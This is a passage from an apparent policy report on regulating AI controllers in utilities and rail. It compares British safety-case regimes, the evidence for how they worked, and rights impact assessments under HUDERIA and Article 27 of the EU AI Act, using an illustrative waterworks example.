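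Cullen preferred goals to prescription for several reasons. Detailed rules encouraged companies to comply with the text instead of studying the risks of their own workplace. The rules were also poorly suited to dangers that arise when parts of an installation interact, as they had on Piper Alpha. Finally, he thought a regulator could not take direct responsibility for managing safety day to day, which had to stay with the operator.

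Paterson adds that the industry keeps changing its technology and knows more about it than the government does. Officials spent nine years on the earlier rules, which supports his point.

Cullen did not want to leave everything to the companies, so he recommended new regulations on construction, equipment, fire and evacuation. These would mainly set goals, supported by non-binding guidance. The regulations that followed kept some specific requirements. Barrell likewise rejected the suggestion that HSE should have no minimum standards and negotiate every case separately.

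The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put the main recommendation into law. An operator had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable. It also had to show that it had an adequate safety management system (its standing arrangements for finding, controlling and reviewing risks) and a way to audit that system. An operator could be prosecuted for failing to follow the procedures in its safety case.

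After November 30, 1995, no installation could legally operate in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case. Barrell argued that it would make no sense to demand a demonstration of safety and then neither accept nor reject it. He also thought offshore workers needed this extra assurance because they were isolated and an accident could escalate quickly. Regulations in 2005 and 2015 kept the acceptance requirement.

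The offshore safety case system needed a much stronger regulator. According to Barrell, HSE's offshore division started in April 1991 with about 100 staff and aimed to have 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise the division's annual funding from £13 million to £35 million over four years. A country that wanted safety cases for AI in its power stations and waterworks would also need to pay for staff who could find weaknesses in those cases.

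### What rail kept and what it dropped

The *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force in February 1994, as the government was breaking up and privatising British Rail. Railtrack, which took over the tracks, assessed the safety cases of the train companies, which were also its customers. In October 1999, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000*, in force from the end of 2000, made the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) responsible for accepting the cases. Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, recommended that the railway inspectorate accept them, according to a summary by the law firm Thompsons.

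In 2006 Britain replaced rail safety cases with certificates, mainly to comply with a European directive that aimed to create a single railway market. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) sets out how the two differ.

| | Safety cases, until 2006 | Certificates, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator had to do | Describe its safety management system in a safety case and follow it | Establish a safety management system that controls the risks of its operation |
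| The regulator's decision | A single acceptance, with a review after three years | A certificate valid for up to five years |
| If the operator no longer met the conditions | No provision for revoking the acceptance | The regulator must revoke the certificate |
| Important changes | HSE had to agree to them first | The operator has to notify the regulator |
| New trains and equipment | HSE had to approve individual items | An independent competent person checks items that add significant risk |

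Rail operators therefore still have to assess and control risks, and most still need permission before they can run trains. They no longer have to produce a detailed safety case for the whole operation or get the regulator to approve each important change in advance. Trams and heritage railways that run at 40 kilometres an hour or less must have a safety management system but need no certificate.

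The new system is stricter in one way, because an operator can lose its certificate. But an operator that wanted to hand a task to an AI system might only have to notify the regulator, whereas under the old system it would have needed HSE's agreement.

The government made the change to reduce paperwork and to shift inspectors' time from reading documents to checking what operators did in practice, not because safety cases had failed. It expected health and safety benefits but could not estimate them. Rail engineers still write safety cases for individual systems. The European standard for electronic signalling, EN 50129, requires one.

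### How the common safety method accepts a risk

Mainline railways also have to follow a European procedure for assessing changes, called the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment. The Department for Transport and ORR's *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* explains that in 2013 this method replaced the check by an independent competent person on the main line. (ORR, the Office of Rail and Road, is Britain's rail regulator.)

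The company proposing a change first decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the technology is, and how easily it could monitor or reverse the change. If the change is significant, the company defines the system and lists its hazards. It can set aside hazards whose risk is broadly acceptable, but must justify every other risk in at least one of three ways.

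Suppose a railway uses radar to check that no car is stuck on a level crossing before a train arrives, and wants to replace the radar with a learned model that reads camera images. For some hazards, the railway can rely on a code of practice, meaning a recognised standard that controls the hazard. For instance, an electrical standard would address the danger of the camera's power supply shocking a maintenance worker.

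The railway can also compare part of the new system with a reference system that has proved safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The two must have similar functions and connections to other equipment, and work in similar conditions. The new crossing's barriers could pass this test if the same barriers work well elsewhere. The railway could not easily use the old radar as a reference for the camera model, because fog, darkness and low sun affect a camera in ways they do not affect radar.

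The remaining option is explicit risk estimation. The railway estimates how often the model will miss a car and how severe the resulting accidents will be, then compares the result with a stated criterion. European rules have set numerical targets for some technical failures since 2015. If a failure could directly cause an accident that kills at least one person but affects very few, the company need not reduce the risk further once the failure occurs no more than once in ten million operating hours. For accidents that could kill many people, the target is one failure in a billion hours.

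Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years, so a trial at one crossing could not show that the railway's camera meets the lower target. The railway would need other evidence or a second way to detect cars. The method lets companies reuse what the industry knows about familiar equipment, and it requires the most work where a learned model replaces that equipment.

The procedure's weak point is that the company itself decides whether a change is significant. A railway that treats a retrained model as a minor software update can avoid the rest of the procedure, although it has to record its reasons. ORR's *European railway safety legislation* notes that EU rail safety law that came into force after the start of 2021 does not apply in Great Britain, so British and European practice may also diverge.

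### Do grids and water supply have a comparable duty?

Britain's closest model for grids and water is its safety regime for gas networks. Under regulations from 1996, a company may not carry gas through a network until HSE has accepted its safety case. The case has to cover shortages as well as leaks, because an interruption of supply is also a safety hazard. If the pressure drops too far, flames go out in people's homes, and unburnt gas can escape when the supply returns.

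A long power cut can kill people, but British grid companies do not have to submit a safety case and wait for a regulator to accept it. Regulations from 2002 require them to prevent danger and interruptions of supply so far as is reasonably practicable. A company could therefore introduce an autopilot like Swissgrid's without an accepted safety case.

The rules for water fall between those for gas and electricity. Water companies in England must assess the risks at every treatment works and its supply system and report to the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which can order improvements. They must consider failed disinfection, for example, much as they would in a safety case. But they don't have to make a full argument that the works is safe, or wait for the inspectorate to accept one. A 2020 EU directive requires similar risk assessments.

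Britain's rules on chlorine show how uneven these duties are. A waterworks that stores 25 tonnes or more of chlorine must submit a safety report under the major-hazard rules, because a leak could poison workers and neighbours. But it does not need an accepted safety case for the controller that adds the chlorine to drinking water.

### What changed offshore

The most direct evidence is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), which combines surveys by Aberdeen University with two studies of HSE's records. By the end of March 1995, inspectors had sent operators 588 formal notes about serious concerns with their safety cases. Thirteen described problems that the operator had to solve before HSE would accept the case.

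Some of the resulting changes were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform after HSE raised the danger of a catastrophic mooring failure. Another agreed to protect the route to the lifeboats from heat. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks were tolerable, so it withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. HSE could trace each of these changes to an inspector's question, which is harder to do for a general improvement in safety.

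HSE also tried to measure the change in risk by comparing the calculated risk before and after planned improvements at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three older platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, but the figures for the other ten installations also imply a reduction of roughly half.

Before the improvements, seven of the 13 had a calculated individual risk above 1 in 1,000 a year, HSE's limit for workers. Afterwards, only one did, a normally unmanned platform whose risk stayed the same. The comparison is rough because HSE's figures are for a person exposed continuously for a year, and offshore workers spend much of their time ashore.

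The operators and their contractors calculated these figures, which are predictions rather than an observed fall in deaths. Some of the planned work was still unfinished. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out because the same methods were used for the before and after figures. It also acknowledged that commercial plans and other safety measures had contributed, so the whole 70% cannot be attributed to the regulations.

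The absolute numbers may also be unreliable. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so 4 expected deaths a year would mean 50 across the industry at the same rate. In a newspaper article, Woolfson, a University of Glasgow critic of the regime, put the industry's deaths, including those on Piper Alpha, at 400 in 25 years, or 16 a year. Either these installations were much more dangerous than average or the calculations overstated the risk.

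Managers' accounts make it harder still to isolate the effect of the regulations. Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies, and nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen Report. Safety cases may still have influenced those ten, because the report had recommended them and companies had started to prepare before the law required it. One company called the regulations a "happy coincidence" that fitted changes it was already making.

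Many managers found the process too bureaucratic. Drilling companies complained that rules written after a fire on a production platform were a poor fit for their rigs, and one company had to prepare separate cases for rigs of identical design. Managers also doubted some of the numerical risk estimates, which outside contractors often produced. Other managers valued the work, and one said that "the Safety Case Regulations forced us to go back to first principles."

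The researchers also collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers, 72% of whom said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, and nearly one in four thought the cases were HSE's orders to make improvements. Confidence based on such misunderstandings is weak evidence of safety. The misunderstandings also suggest that many workers had not helped prepare the cases, although they knew the equipment best.

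The regulations cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995, near the bottom of HSE's forecast of £1.2 billion to £2 billion. HSE expected benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from reducing smaller accidents. By 1995 companies could quantify very little of this benefit, though HSE had predicted that the benefits would be modest at first.

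Later inspections showed that installations with accepted safety cases could still be poorly maintained. Paterson reports that HSE inspected about 100 installations after becoming concerned about their condition, and published the results in 2007. Structures and the main barriers containing oil and gas were in reasonable order, but pipes and valves elsewhere were deteriorating. Some companies struggled to track which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance. HSE also found that senior managers made spending decisions without adequately understanding how worn safety equipment affected the risks.

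Operators were supposed to keep safety cases up to date as "living documents", so these findings showed a serious failure. Paterson still concludes that the approach is sound if the regulator watches for risks the industry is overlooking. For an AI controller, inspectors would have to check whether the probes, shut-offs and staff training described in the safety case are still in place at the plant.

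When Paterson wrote in 2011, the offshore regime had not yet faced a major disaster. This is encouraging but proves little. If the old rules would have allowed a disaster like Piper Alpha once every 25 years on average, there would still have been a 49% chance of none in the 18 years from 1993 to 2011.

### What changed in rail

The evidence from rail is weaker because it consists largely of opinions. The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) found that 71% of respondents thought the 2006 rules worked well. ORR sent the survey to 426 organisations, but only 56 people or organisations answered. Companies may also approve of the rules because they are easy to follow rather than because they improve safety.

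The review draws on an earlier study, from 2010, that addressed safety more directly. Of those who responded, 60% thought safety management systems under the new rules had made no difference to safety, 20% thought they had improved it and 13% thought they had made it worse. The final survey had only 23 responses, so these percentages represent few organisations. The result fits the government's aim of maintaining safety while reducing bureaucracy, but it cannot show whether safety cases had protected passengers better.

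The costs are just as unclear. In 2006 the government estimated that a typical train company would spend up to about £8,400 a year, in 2016 prices, on maintaining its safety management system. Companies later reported anything from £1,000 to £1.5 million. Some had apparently included the whole cost of managing safety day to day, while others counted only updates to the documents. The 2010 study was meant to include a full cost-benefit analysis, but too few companies supplied figures.

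The next review, in 2021, also recommended keeping the rules, based on 32 survey responses. No passenger group or trade union responded, so the survey missed people who bear the risk. In March 2025, ORR published ten recommendations after examining whether rail companies systematically test what is reasonably practicable, according to its *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*. This kind of review could reveal more than another satisfaction survey because it examines how companies make decisions.

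### Objections and replies

Woolfson argued in the 1990s that goal-based regulation gave the oil industry too much discretion. He claimed that companies resisted any specific target as "old-fashioned" and "prescriptive", and that the government was helping them remove rules. He cites an inspection that found serious maintenance failures on Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. According to some of his sources, 11 important safety valves did not work properly when the platform shut down. The regulator asked for a written reply within 28 days.

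Woolfson also says that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha, and that companies were manipulating their injury statistics. If they were hiding injuries, the true record would have been even worse. But most injuries come from falls, lifting and similar accidents, so the injury rate is a poor guide to the chance of a rare explosion. His evidence is stronger on enforcement, which matters because letting operators choose their own means of control works only if inspectors are willing to reject bad choices.

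After the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the American legal scholar Rena Steinzor raised a similar concern, suggesting that BP's experience with safety cases in the North Sea may have contributed to its attitude to risk. Paterson replies that critics must say what they would replace safety cases with. A return to prescription would require the regulator to write detailed rules for an industry even more complex than the one Cullen examined. A regulator that tried to prescribe the design of every learned controller would face the same difficulty.

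Britain can use both goals and rules. A regulator could require an independent shut-off on every automatic chlorine doser and still make the operator argue that the whole system is safe. This would stop an operator from using a clever argument to avoid a basic precaution.

The worst known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, and Haddon-Cave found that it had missed serious dangers in the design. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a paperwork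 exercise.

When BAE Systems handed over its work on the safety case, the document still listed about 40% of the hazards as "open" and another 30% as "unclassified", yet the project continued as if the analysis were complete. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the deaths. He therefore wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having people who knew the aircraft write them.

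The operator of a waterworks could make the same mistake with an AI controller that had run for two years without an accident. If the operator assumed from this record that the controller was safe, it might write the safety case to confirm that assumption and leave hazards such as a faulty probe unresolved. A reviewer can guard against this by first asking for the list of unresolved hazards.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. They will tend to look for evidence that it is safe and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. Even honest and competent engineers can do this. She thinks they should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

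Bloomfield and Rushby share this concern and respond to it by recording doubts as "defeaters". Another response is review by people outside the company. HSE's 588 notes show that inspectors found weaknesses in cases operators had thought good enough to submit. But a reviewer who sees only the evidence the company chose may inherit the company's bias, so the reviewer also needs access to failed tests and to the staff who run the plant.

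Leveson also complains that most writing on safety cases offers opinions or advice on how to prepare them, with little data on whether they work. The British evaluations support her criticism, since HSE calculated changes in risk without a comparison group and the rail reviews relied mostly on companies' opinions. HSE could have produced better evidence in the early 1990s, when it was accepting offshore cases one at a time, by comparing gas leaks on installations whose cases it had accepted with leaks on similar installations still waiting for a decision. A regulator that introduced safety cases for AI controllers in stages could make this comparison, provided that it started recording failures and near misses at every plant before it received the first case.

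## How does a rights impact assessment work, and does it change decisions?

A rights assessment should end with a decision about whether to use the system, what to change beforehand and how anyone it harms can complain. The method comes from business and human rights practice, and European institutions have adapted it for AI. European human rights law treats regulating dangerous activities as part of the right to life, so some safety duties are also rights duties. There is much less evidence that assessments change decisions. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reported in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that none of the AI suppliers and users it interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way.

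### From company conduct to AI

Human rights impact assessments date from the 1990s, when researchers proposed one for health policies. According to *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025), they became popular after 2011, when the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. To respect human rights, a company must find out whom its work could harm, act on the findings and check the results.

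A rights impact assessment changes which risks a company looks for. A water company's ordinary risk register might list a lawsuit from customers who lost their water supply, while a rights assessment would list the loss of water itself, even if no customer could afford to sue.

The usual test of a harm's severity also comes from the Guiding Principles. It is based on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, applies the same test to AI in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, drafted the original proposal for HUDERIA.

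The EU's version is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out. "Fundamental rights" is the EU's name for the rights in its Charter, and Lasek-Markey and Hogan consider them largely the same in substance as human rights.

### The assessment step by step

Suppose the imaginary waterworks that wanted AI to dose its chlorine also wants a model to run the pumps that supply its 200,000 customers. The model would save £150,000 a year in electricity by keeping the water pressure as low as the rules allow. (All figures for this example are illustrative.)

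The assessors write down what the model controls, what data it reads, how often it acts and who can overrule it. Here the model resets every pump every five minutes, using pressure sensors and customers' smart meters, while one operator watches the whole network. The assessors also describe how the pumps run now, so they can tell what harm the AI would add.

**Identify the affected groups.** Water pressure is lowest on a hill where 7,000 people live. Six of them use dialysis machines at home, which need a steady supply of water. The hill is also home to 600 of the city's 1,000 residents of sheltered housing for older and disabled people. The Council of Europe uses "level of exposure" to mean the proportion of a group that a system harms. If pressure drops across the hill, the level of exposure is 3.5% for all customers but 60% for people in sheltered housing.

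**List the rights.** The model could affect at least six.

| Right | How the pump model could affect it |
|---|---|
| Life | A dialysis machine stops during treatment. |
| Water | Households on the hill cannot draw enough to drink, cook and wash. |
| Equal treatment | Older and disabled people bear most of the low pressure. |
| Privacy | Meter readings reveal when a home is empty. |
| Property | A sudden rise in pressure bursts a pipe and floods basements. |
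| Effective remedy | A customer cannot find out why the tap ran dry or get anyone to fix it. |

The right to water has a less settled legal basis than the others. The UN General Assembly recognised it in 2010, but neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor the EU Charter has a separate article on it. A European assessor would therefore also refer to the rights to life, health and private life.

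Assessors should not rely on a standard checklist for this step. HUDERIA's list has eight areas of concern for public infrastructure, including physical integrity, health and property, but only equality for energy management by private companies. A power cut is just as dangerous to a patient on a ventilator when a private company runs the grid. The Council of Europe describes the list as illustrative, so assessors can add what is missing.

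**Judge the severity.** The assessors consider the scale, scope and reversibility of each harm separately.

| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dialysis machine loses its water supply | Very serious, possibly fatal | 6 patients | Not if the patient dies or suffers lasting injury |
| Taps on the hill slow to a trickle in the evening | Moderate | 7,000 people, for as long as the model runs | Largely, once the company raises the pressure |
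| Meter readings leak and show when people are out | Minor for most people | 200,000 people | No |
| A burst pipe floods homes | Moderate | About 20 homes a year | Mostly, through repairs and compensation |

The scale of a harm can vary from person to person. A leaked meter reading matters little to most customers but could endanger someone hiding from a violent partner. Assessors also estimate how likely each harm is, as engineers do in a safety case.

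Many rights, including privacy, allow some interference if there is a good enough reason. Assessors therefore test whether the interference is necessary and proportionate. They ask whether the system has a legitimate aim, whether it achieves that aim, whether a less harmful option would also work, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining harm.

Saving electricity is a legitimate aim. But if the model could keep the hill at its present pressure and still save £120,000 a year, the company would be lowering the pressure only to save the other £30,000, which would be hard to justify to a dialysis patient. Similarly, the model does not need individual meter readings if hourly totals for each street predict demand almost as well.

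Assessors consult residents, who can correct their assumptions. The caretaker of a tower block may know, for example, that its booster pump cuts out whenever the street pressure dips, so the upper floors lose water long before the company's sensors show a problem. The Council of Europe also advises assessors to consider how their own background limits what they notice. Engineers who all live in the valley, where water pressure is higher, may overlook low pressure because they have never had it at home.

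**Mitigate.** HUDERIA ranks the possible responses from best to worst: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The company could avoid the low pressure by setting a higher minimum pressure for the hill. It could mitigate the danger to dialysis patients with an alarm that gives the operator time to act. After a flood, it could restore the damaged homes and compensate people for what it could not repair. Compensation comes last because it often cannot make up for the harm, especially when a patient has died.

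Many organisations rely on human oversight at this step. FRA warns that human oversight cannot be the only safeguard, because people tend to trust a system's output too much. One operator watching a whole city's pumps could easily miss a problem affecting six homes.

People affected by the model need a way to complain and get the problem fixed. A customer whose tap runs dry, for example, needs to know that a model controls the pumps and whom to call. The person who answers must be able to get the pressure raised, not just record the complaint. The company also has to keep the model's past settings, because the customer could not show what caused the problem without them.

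The assessors repeat the relevant steps when something important changes, such as when the company retrains the model or a developer builds a care home on the hill.

### What Article 27 and HUDERIA ask for

Article 27 is a short list of legal requirements, while HUDERIA is a long set of voluntary suggestions. The table compares HUDERIA with the text of Article 27 on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 27*).

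| | Article 27 (FRIA) | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain users of AI in credit and insurance | Any public or private organisation that chooses to |
| Description of the use | The deployer's processes, and how long and how often it will use the system | The purpose, setting, data and degree of human involvement |
| People affected | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | The same, with attention to those who are most vulnerable |
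| Harm | Specific risks to those people, using the provider's information | The scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each harm |
| Whether to use AI at all | Not on the list | A set of "zero questions" |
| Consultation | Not on the list | Five suggested steps, all optional |
| Response | Human oversight, and measures for when the risks materialise, including complaints | Avoid, mitigate, restore or compensate, with access to remedies |
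| Outside check | The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority | None required |
| Review | The deployer updates the assessment when its contents go out of date | Regular review until the system's retirement |

HUDERIA's most useful addition is its "zero questions", where the organisation considers whether existing technology would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough and whether it has the staff to control the risks. If the answers are bad enough, the organisation can drop the project before spending more on it. HUDERIA also includes a triage step, which lets an organisation end the assessment early when a system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights.

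Article 27 of the AI Act requires the deployer to state what it will do if the risks materialise, but apart from human oversight, it does not require the deployer to say how it will prevent them. A waterworks could meet this requirement by promising to answer complaints about low pressure within two days. The Act partly closes this gap by requiring the provider to identify and manage risks to fundamental rights while it develops a high-risk system.

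Deployers can rely on earlier assessments of similar uses or on the provider's assessment. Many will also have completed a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. Newer wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* lets them cite or copy the relevant parts of that assessment. This saves work, but a data protection assessment of the pump model would tend to focus on the meter readings, while the most serious harm comes from the pumps.

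Article 27 exempts AI in critical infrastructure, so a real waterworks would have to use either method by choice.

### When safety is a human right

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that the right to life, Article 2 of the European Convention, requires states to regulate dangerous activities. The main case concerned a rubbish tip beside a slum in Ümraniye, Istanbul. An expert report warned of its dangers in May 1991. In April 1993, methane in the tip exploded and set off a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, according to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*.

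Turkey lost before a smaller panel of judges and took its arguments to the court's Grand Chamber. It said that if states were responsible for accidents like this, merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could give someone a claim. It also said that Öneryıldız had knowingly built his home illegally beside the tip, and that no government could move thousands of people and a waste site overnight. His lawyer replied that ventilation shafts would have been enough to prevent the disaster.

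In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that states must take appropriate steps to protect life in any activity, public or private, that may endanger it, especially industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. *Asserting the Right to Life* describes the case as the court's first successful right-to-life claim in an industrial context. The court also decided the case under the rights to property and to an effective remedy.

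The Grand Chamber said the state's rules must control who gets a licence, how the operator sets up, runs and secures the site, and how officials supervise it. The rules must also require everyone involved to take practical steps to protect the public, and provide a way to find faults in the process and errors by the people responsible. The judges particularly stressed the public's right to information about the danger.

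A good safety case system would meet many of these demands, although the court did not require one. The state itself has the duty to impose suitable obligations on operators. If a government set no rules for an AI system that could poison a city's water, it would risk violating the right to life.

After a fatal accident, the state must also hold an independent and impartial investigation that can lead to criminal penalties where the facts justify them. The European Court of Human Rights justified this duty by noting that public authorities are often the only ones who know enough to establish what happened. With a learned controller, even the authorities may not know enough. The expert Wilden interviewed said that most utilities cannot reconstruct what an AI system read or did. A state that let such a system dose drinking water without keeping records might be unable to investigate a death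 properly.

A recent judgment extends this line of cases to slow and uncertain harm. For decades, criminal groups and others dumped, buried and burned waste in a part of southern Italy known as the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), where about 2.9 million people live. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. In 1997 an informer told a parliamentary commission about the systematic burial of hazardous waste, but his statements remained a state secret until 2013.

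In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the court found that Italy had violated the right to life under Article 2 by failing to respond to dangerous pollution with the diligence required. Scientific uncertainty about how the pollution had affected a particular applicant's health did not excuse Italy, because it was enough that the risk was serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent. *Putting Out Fires* (2025), a note by the barristers' group FTB Chambers, calls this the court's first finding of an Article 2 violation in an environmental pollution case. Heri (2025) describes the judgment as adding duties of due diligence and a "risk-based approach to causality".

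The court told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up an independent monitoring body and create a public information platform within two years of the judgment becoming final, according to its notice *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025).

Neither case involved AI or automatic control, so it is uncertain how the court would treat a learned controller. The Italian case suggests that residents could sometimes bring a claim before anyone fell ill, but they would need evidence of a real and imminent danger. Showing that a controller is new or hard to understand would probably not be enough. The court also rejected the claims of the environmental associations and of some applicants who could not show that they or their relatives had lived in the polluted area. Residents complaining about their water might likewise need records showing which streets received the affected water.

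### What organisations do in practice

FRA held 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025 with experts and organisations that supplied or used AI. The systems were used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain or Sweden. The study did not cover critical infrastructure.

The suppliers and users mostly assessed data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also looked for discrimination, which FRA considers an improvement on what it found in 2020. They rarely considered other rights. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. A water company that assessed its AI the same way might check that customers' meter readings are protected without considering which customers could lose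 their water supply.

Several organisations relied on informal discussion. One supplier of employment software held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its tests, and said these worked as a risk management system, although nobody called them that. A user of AI in asylum cases said it was an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise the rights to asylum, a fair trial and non-discrimination. Another supplier had not written internal guidelines because its customers showed too little interest in fundamental rights.

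Even formal checks did not always lead to changes. One employer measured its system's bias by age and gender, which raised awareness but produced no new processes, measures or policies. In another case, two audits of a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour concluded that its variables caused no bias. If the auditors were right, leaving the system alone was correct, so a lack of changes does not prove that an assessment failed.

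The most encouraging evidence that rights assessments can change decisions is an expert's opinion about a past failure. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of an algorithm. An employment expert told FRA that nobody seemed to have asked whether the system violated fundamental rights, and that if officials had asked, they would probably have decided against using it. That is plausible, but officials determined to catch fraud might have completed an assessment and used the system anyway.

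The Netherlands has a government template for assessing how algorithms affect human rights. One expert's organisation uses it for clients and has developed a simpler version with questions about 50 rights. The assessors first ask what the system does and where, to exclude the rights it does not affect. The expert says many clients request checks that the AI Act does not require, though the expert works for an organisation that provides them.

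FRA's interviews describe practice before the Article 27 duty applied and before deployers had an official template. They do not show how often assessments change or stop a system, because FRA mainly asked how organisations classify and assess AI and what guidance they need. There is better evidence that safety cases change decisions, since HSE traced new mooring lines and the withdrawal of a drilling rig to its inspectors' questions.

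A regulator could collect similar evidence for rights assessments by asking each deployer for its plans before and after the assessment. It could then count the systems that deployers changed, delayed or abandoned, and check a year later whether the changes remained. The waterworks, for example, would have to show that it had kept the higher minimum pressure on the hill after the next round of cost cutting.

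### Criticisms of the method

No agreed threshold separates an acceptable effect on rights from an unacceptable one. The Council of Europe lets assessors combine scale, scope, reversibility and probability however they like, and their choice can decide the result. Suppose the waterworks scores each part of severity from 1 to 5. The danger to dialysis patients gets 5 for scale, 1 for scope and 5 for irreversibility, while the leak of meter readings gets 2, 5 and 4. The leak ranks as worse, 40 to 25, if the assessors multiply the scores, but the two harms tie at 11 if they add them.

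The company could prevent this by deciding in advance that any credible risk to life counts as severe, however few people it affects. HUDERIA supports this idea by advising assessors to take account of grave harm to a small number of people. Courts still ultimately decide whether someone's rights have been violated. Safety law also leaves room for judgement, since the ALARP factor for the public can range from 2 to 10.

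A more serious problem is that deployers assess themselves. Under Article 27 they must notify the authority of the results but do not have to wait for its approval. Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out that the AI Act contains no explicit penalty for breaching Article 27. Self-assessment can also be unreliable. In FRA's interviews, people asked about the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

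Operators write their own safety cases too, but HSE can refuse to accept an offshore case. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Under the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need for their work and, in some situations, request technical tests of a high-risk system. Whether they use these powers will depend largely on their budgets. FRA has found that some data protection authorities already struggle to carry out their duties.

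Rights assessments can also be technically weak. None of the six items in Article 27 specifically requires a test result, so a deployer could write that low pressure "may affect older customers" without measuring the effect. Organisations that try to measure unfairness often lack data on sensitive characteristics, and reducing bias against one group can affect another. One employer told FRA that ten different measures of bias could lead to ten different conclusions.

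Much of the harm that infrastructure operators can cause is physical and varies by place, which makes unequal service easier to detect. The waterworks could run the pump model for four weeks and compare how long each district's pressure stayed below the minimum. If the average was 40 minutes a week on the hill and two minutes in the valley, the company would have clear evidence of unequal service without asking anyone's age or ethnicity. It would need census or housing data only to find out which groups were affected most.

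Consultation often comes too late to affect decisions. Article 27 requires an assessment before the first use, and by then the deployer may have signed a contract and trained its staff. HUDERIA encourages earlier involvement but does not require it, and when the Council of Europe published the method in April 2026, it had not yet produced the detailed consultation tools.

Public bodies could deal with this by making the assessment part of procurement, a possibility Lasek-Markey and Hogan raise. The waterworks could talk to residents of the hill before inviting bids and make maintaining their current water pressure a condition of the contract. If it waited until the model was ready to run, it might have to pay the supplier to change the model, and the £30,000 a year would already be in the budget.

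## What does the law require before AI takes a control function?

Water and power companies in the EU, the United States and Britain do not have to produce both a safety case and a rights assessment before AI takes over a control function. The EU comes closest to requiring both. From December 2027, its AI Act will require suppliers of some of these systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it exempts the companies that use the systems from the fundamental rights impact assessment. American rules on high-impact AI apply to federal agencies, not private utilities, and Britain relies mainly on general safety law.

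### Infrastructure in the AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The provider (the supplier) and the deployer (the user) must meet certain conditions to sell or use these systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a train, or because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose.

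Point 2 of Annex III covers AI intended for use as a "safety component" in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that these parts are included because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life.

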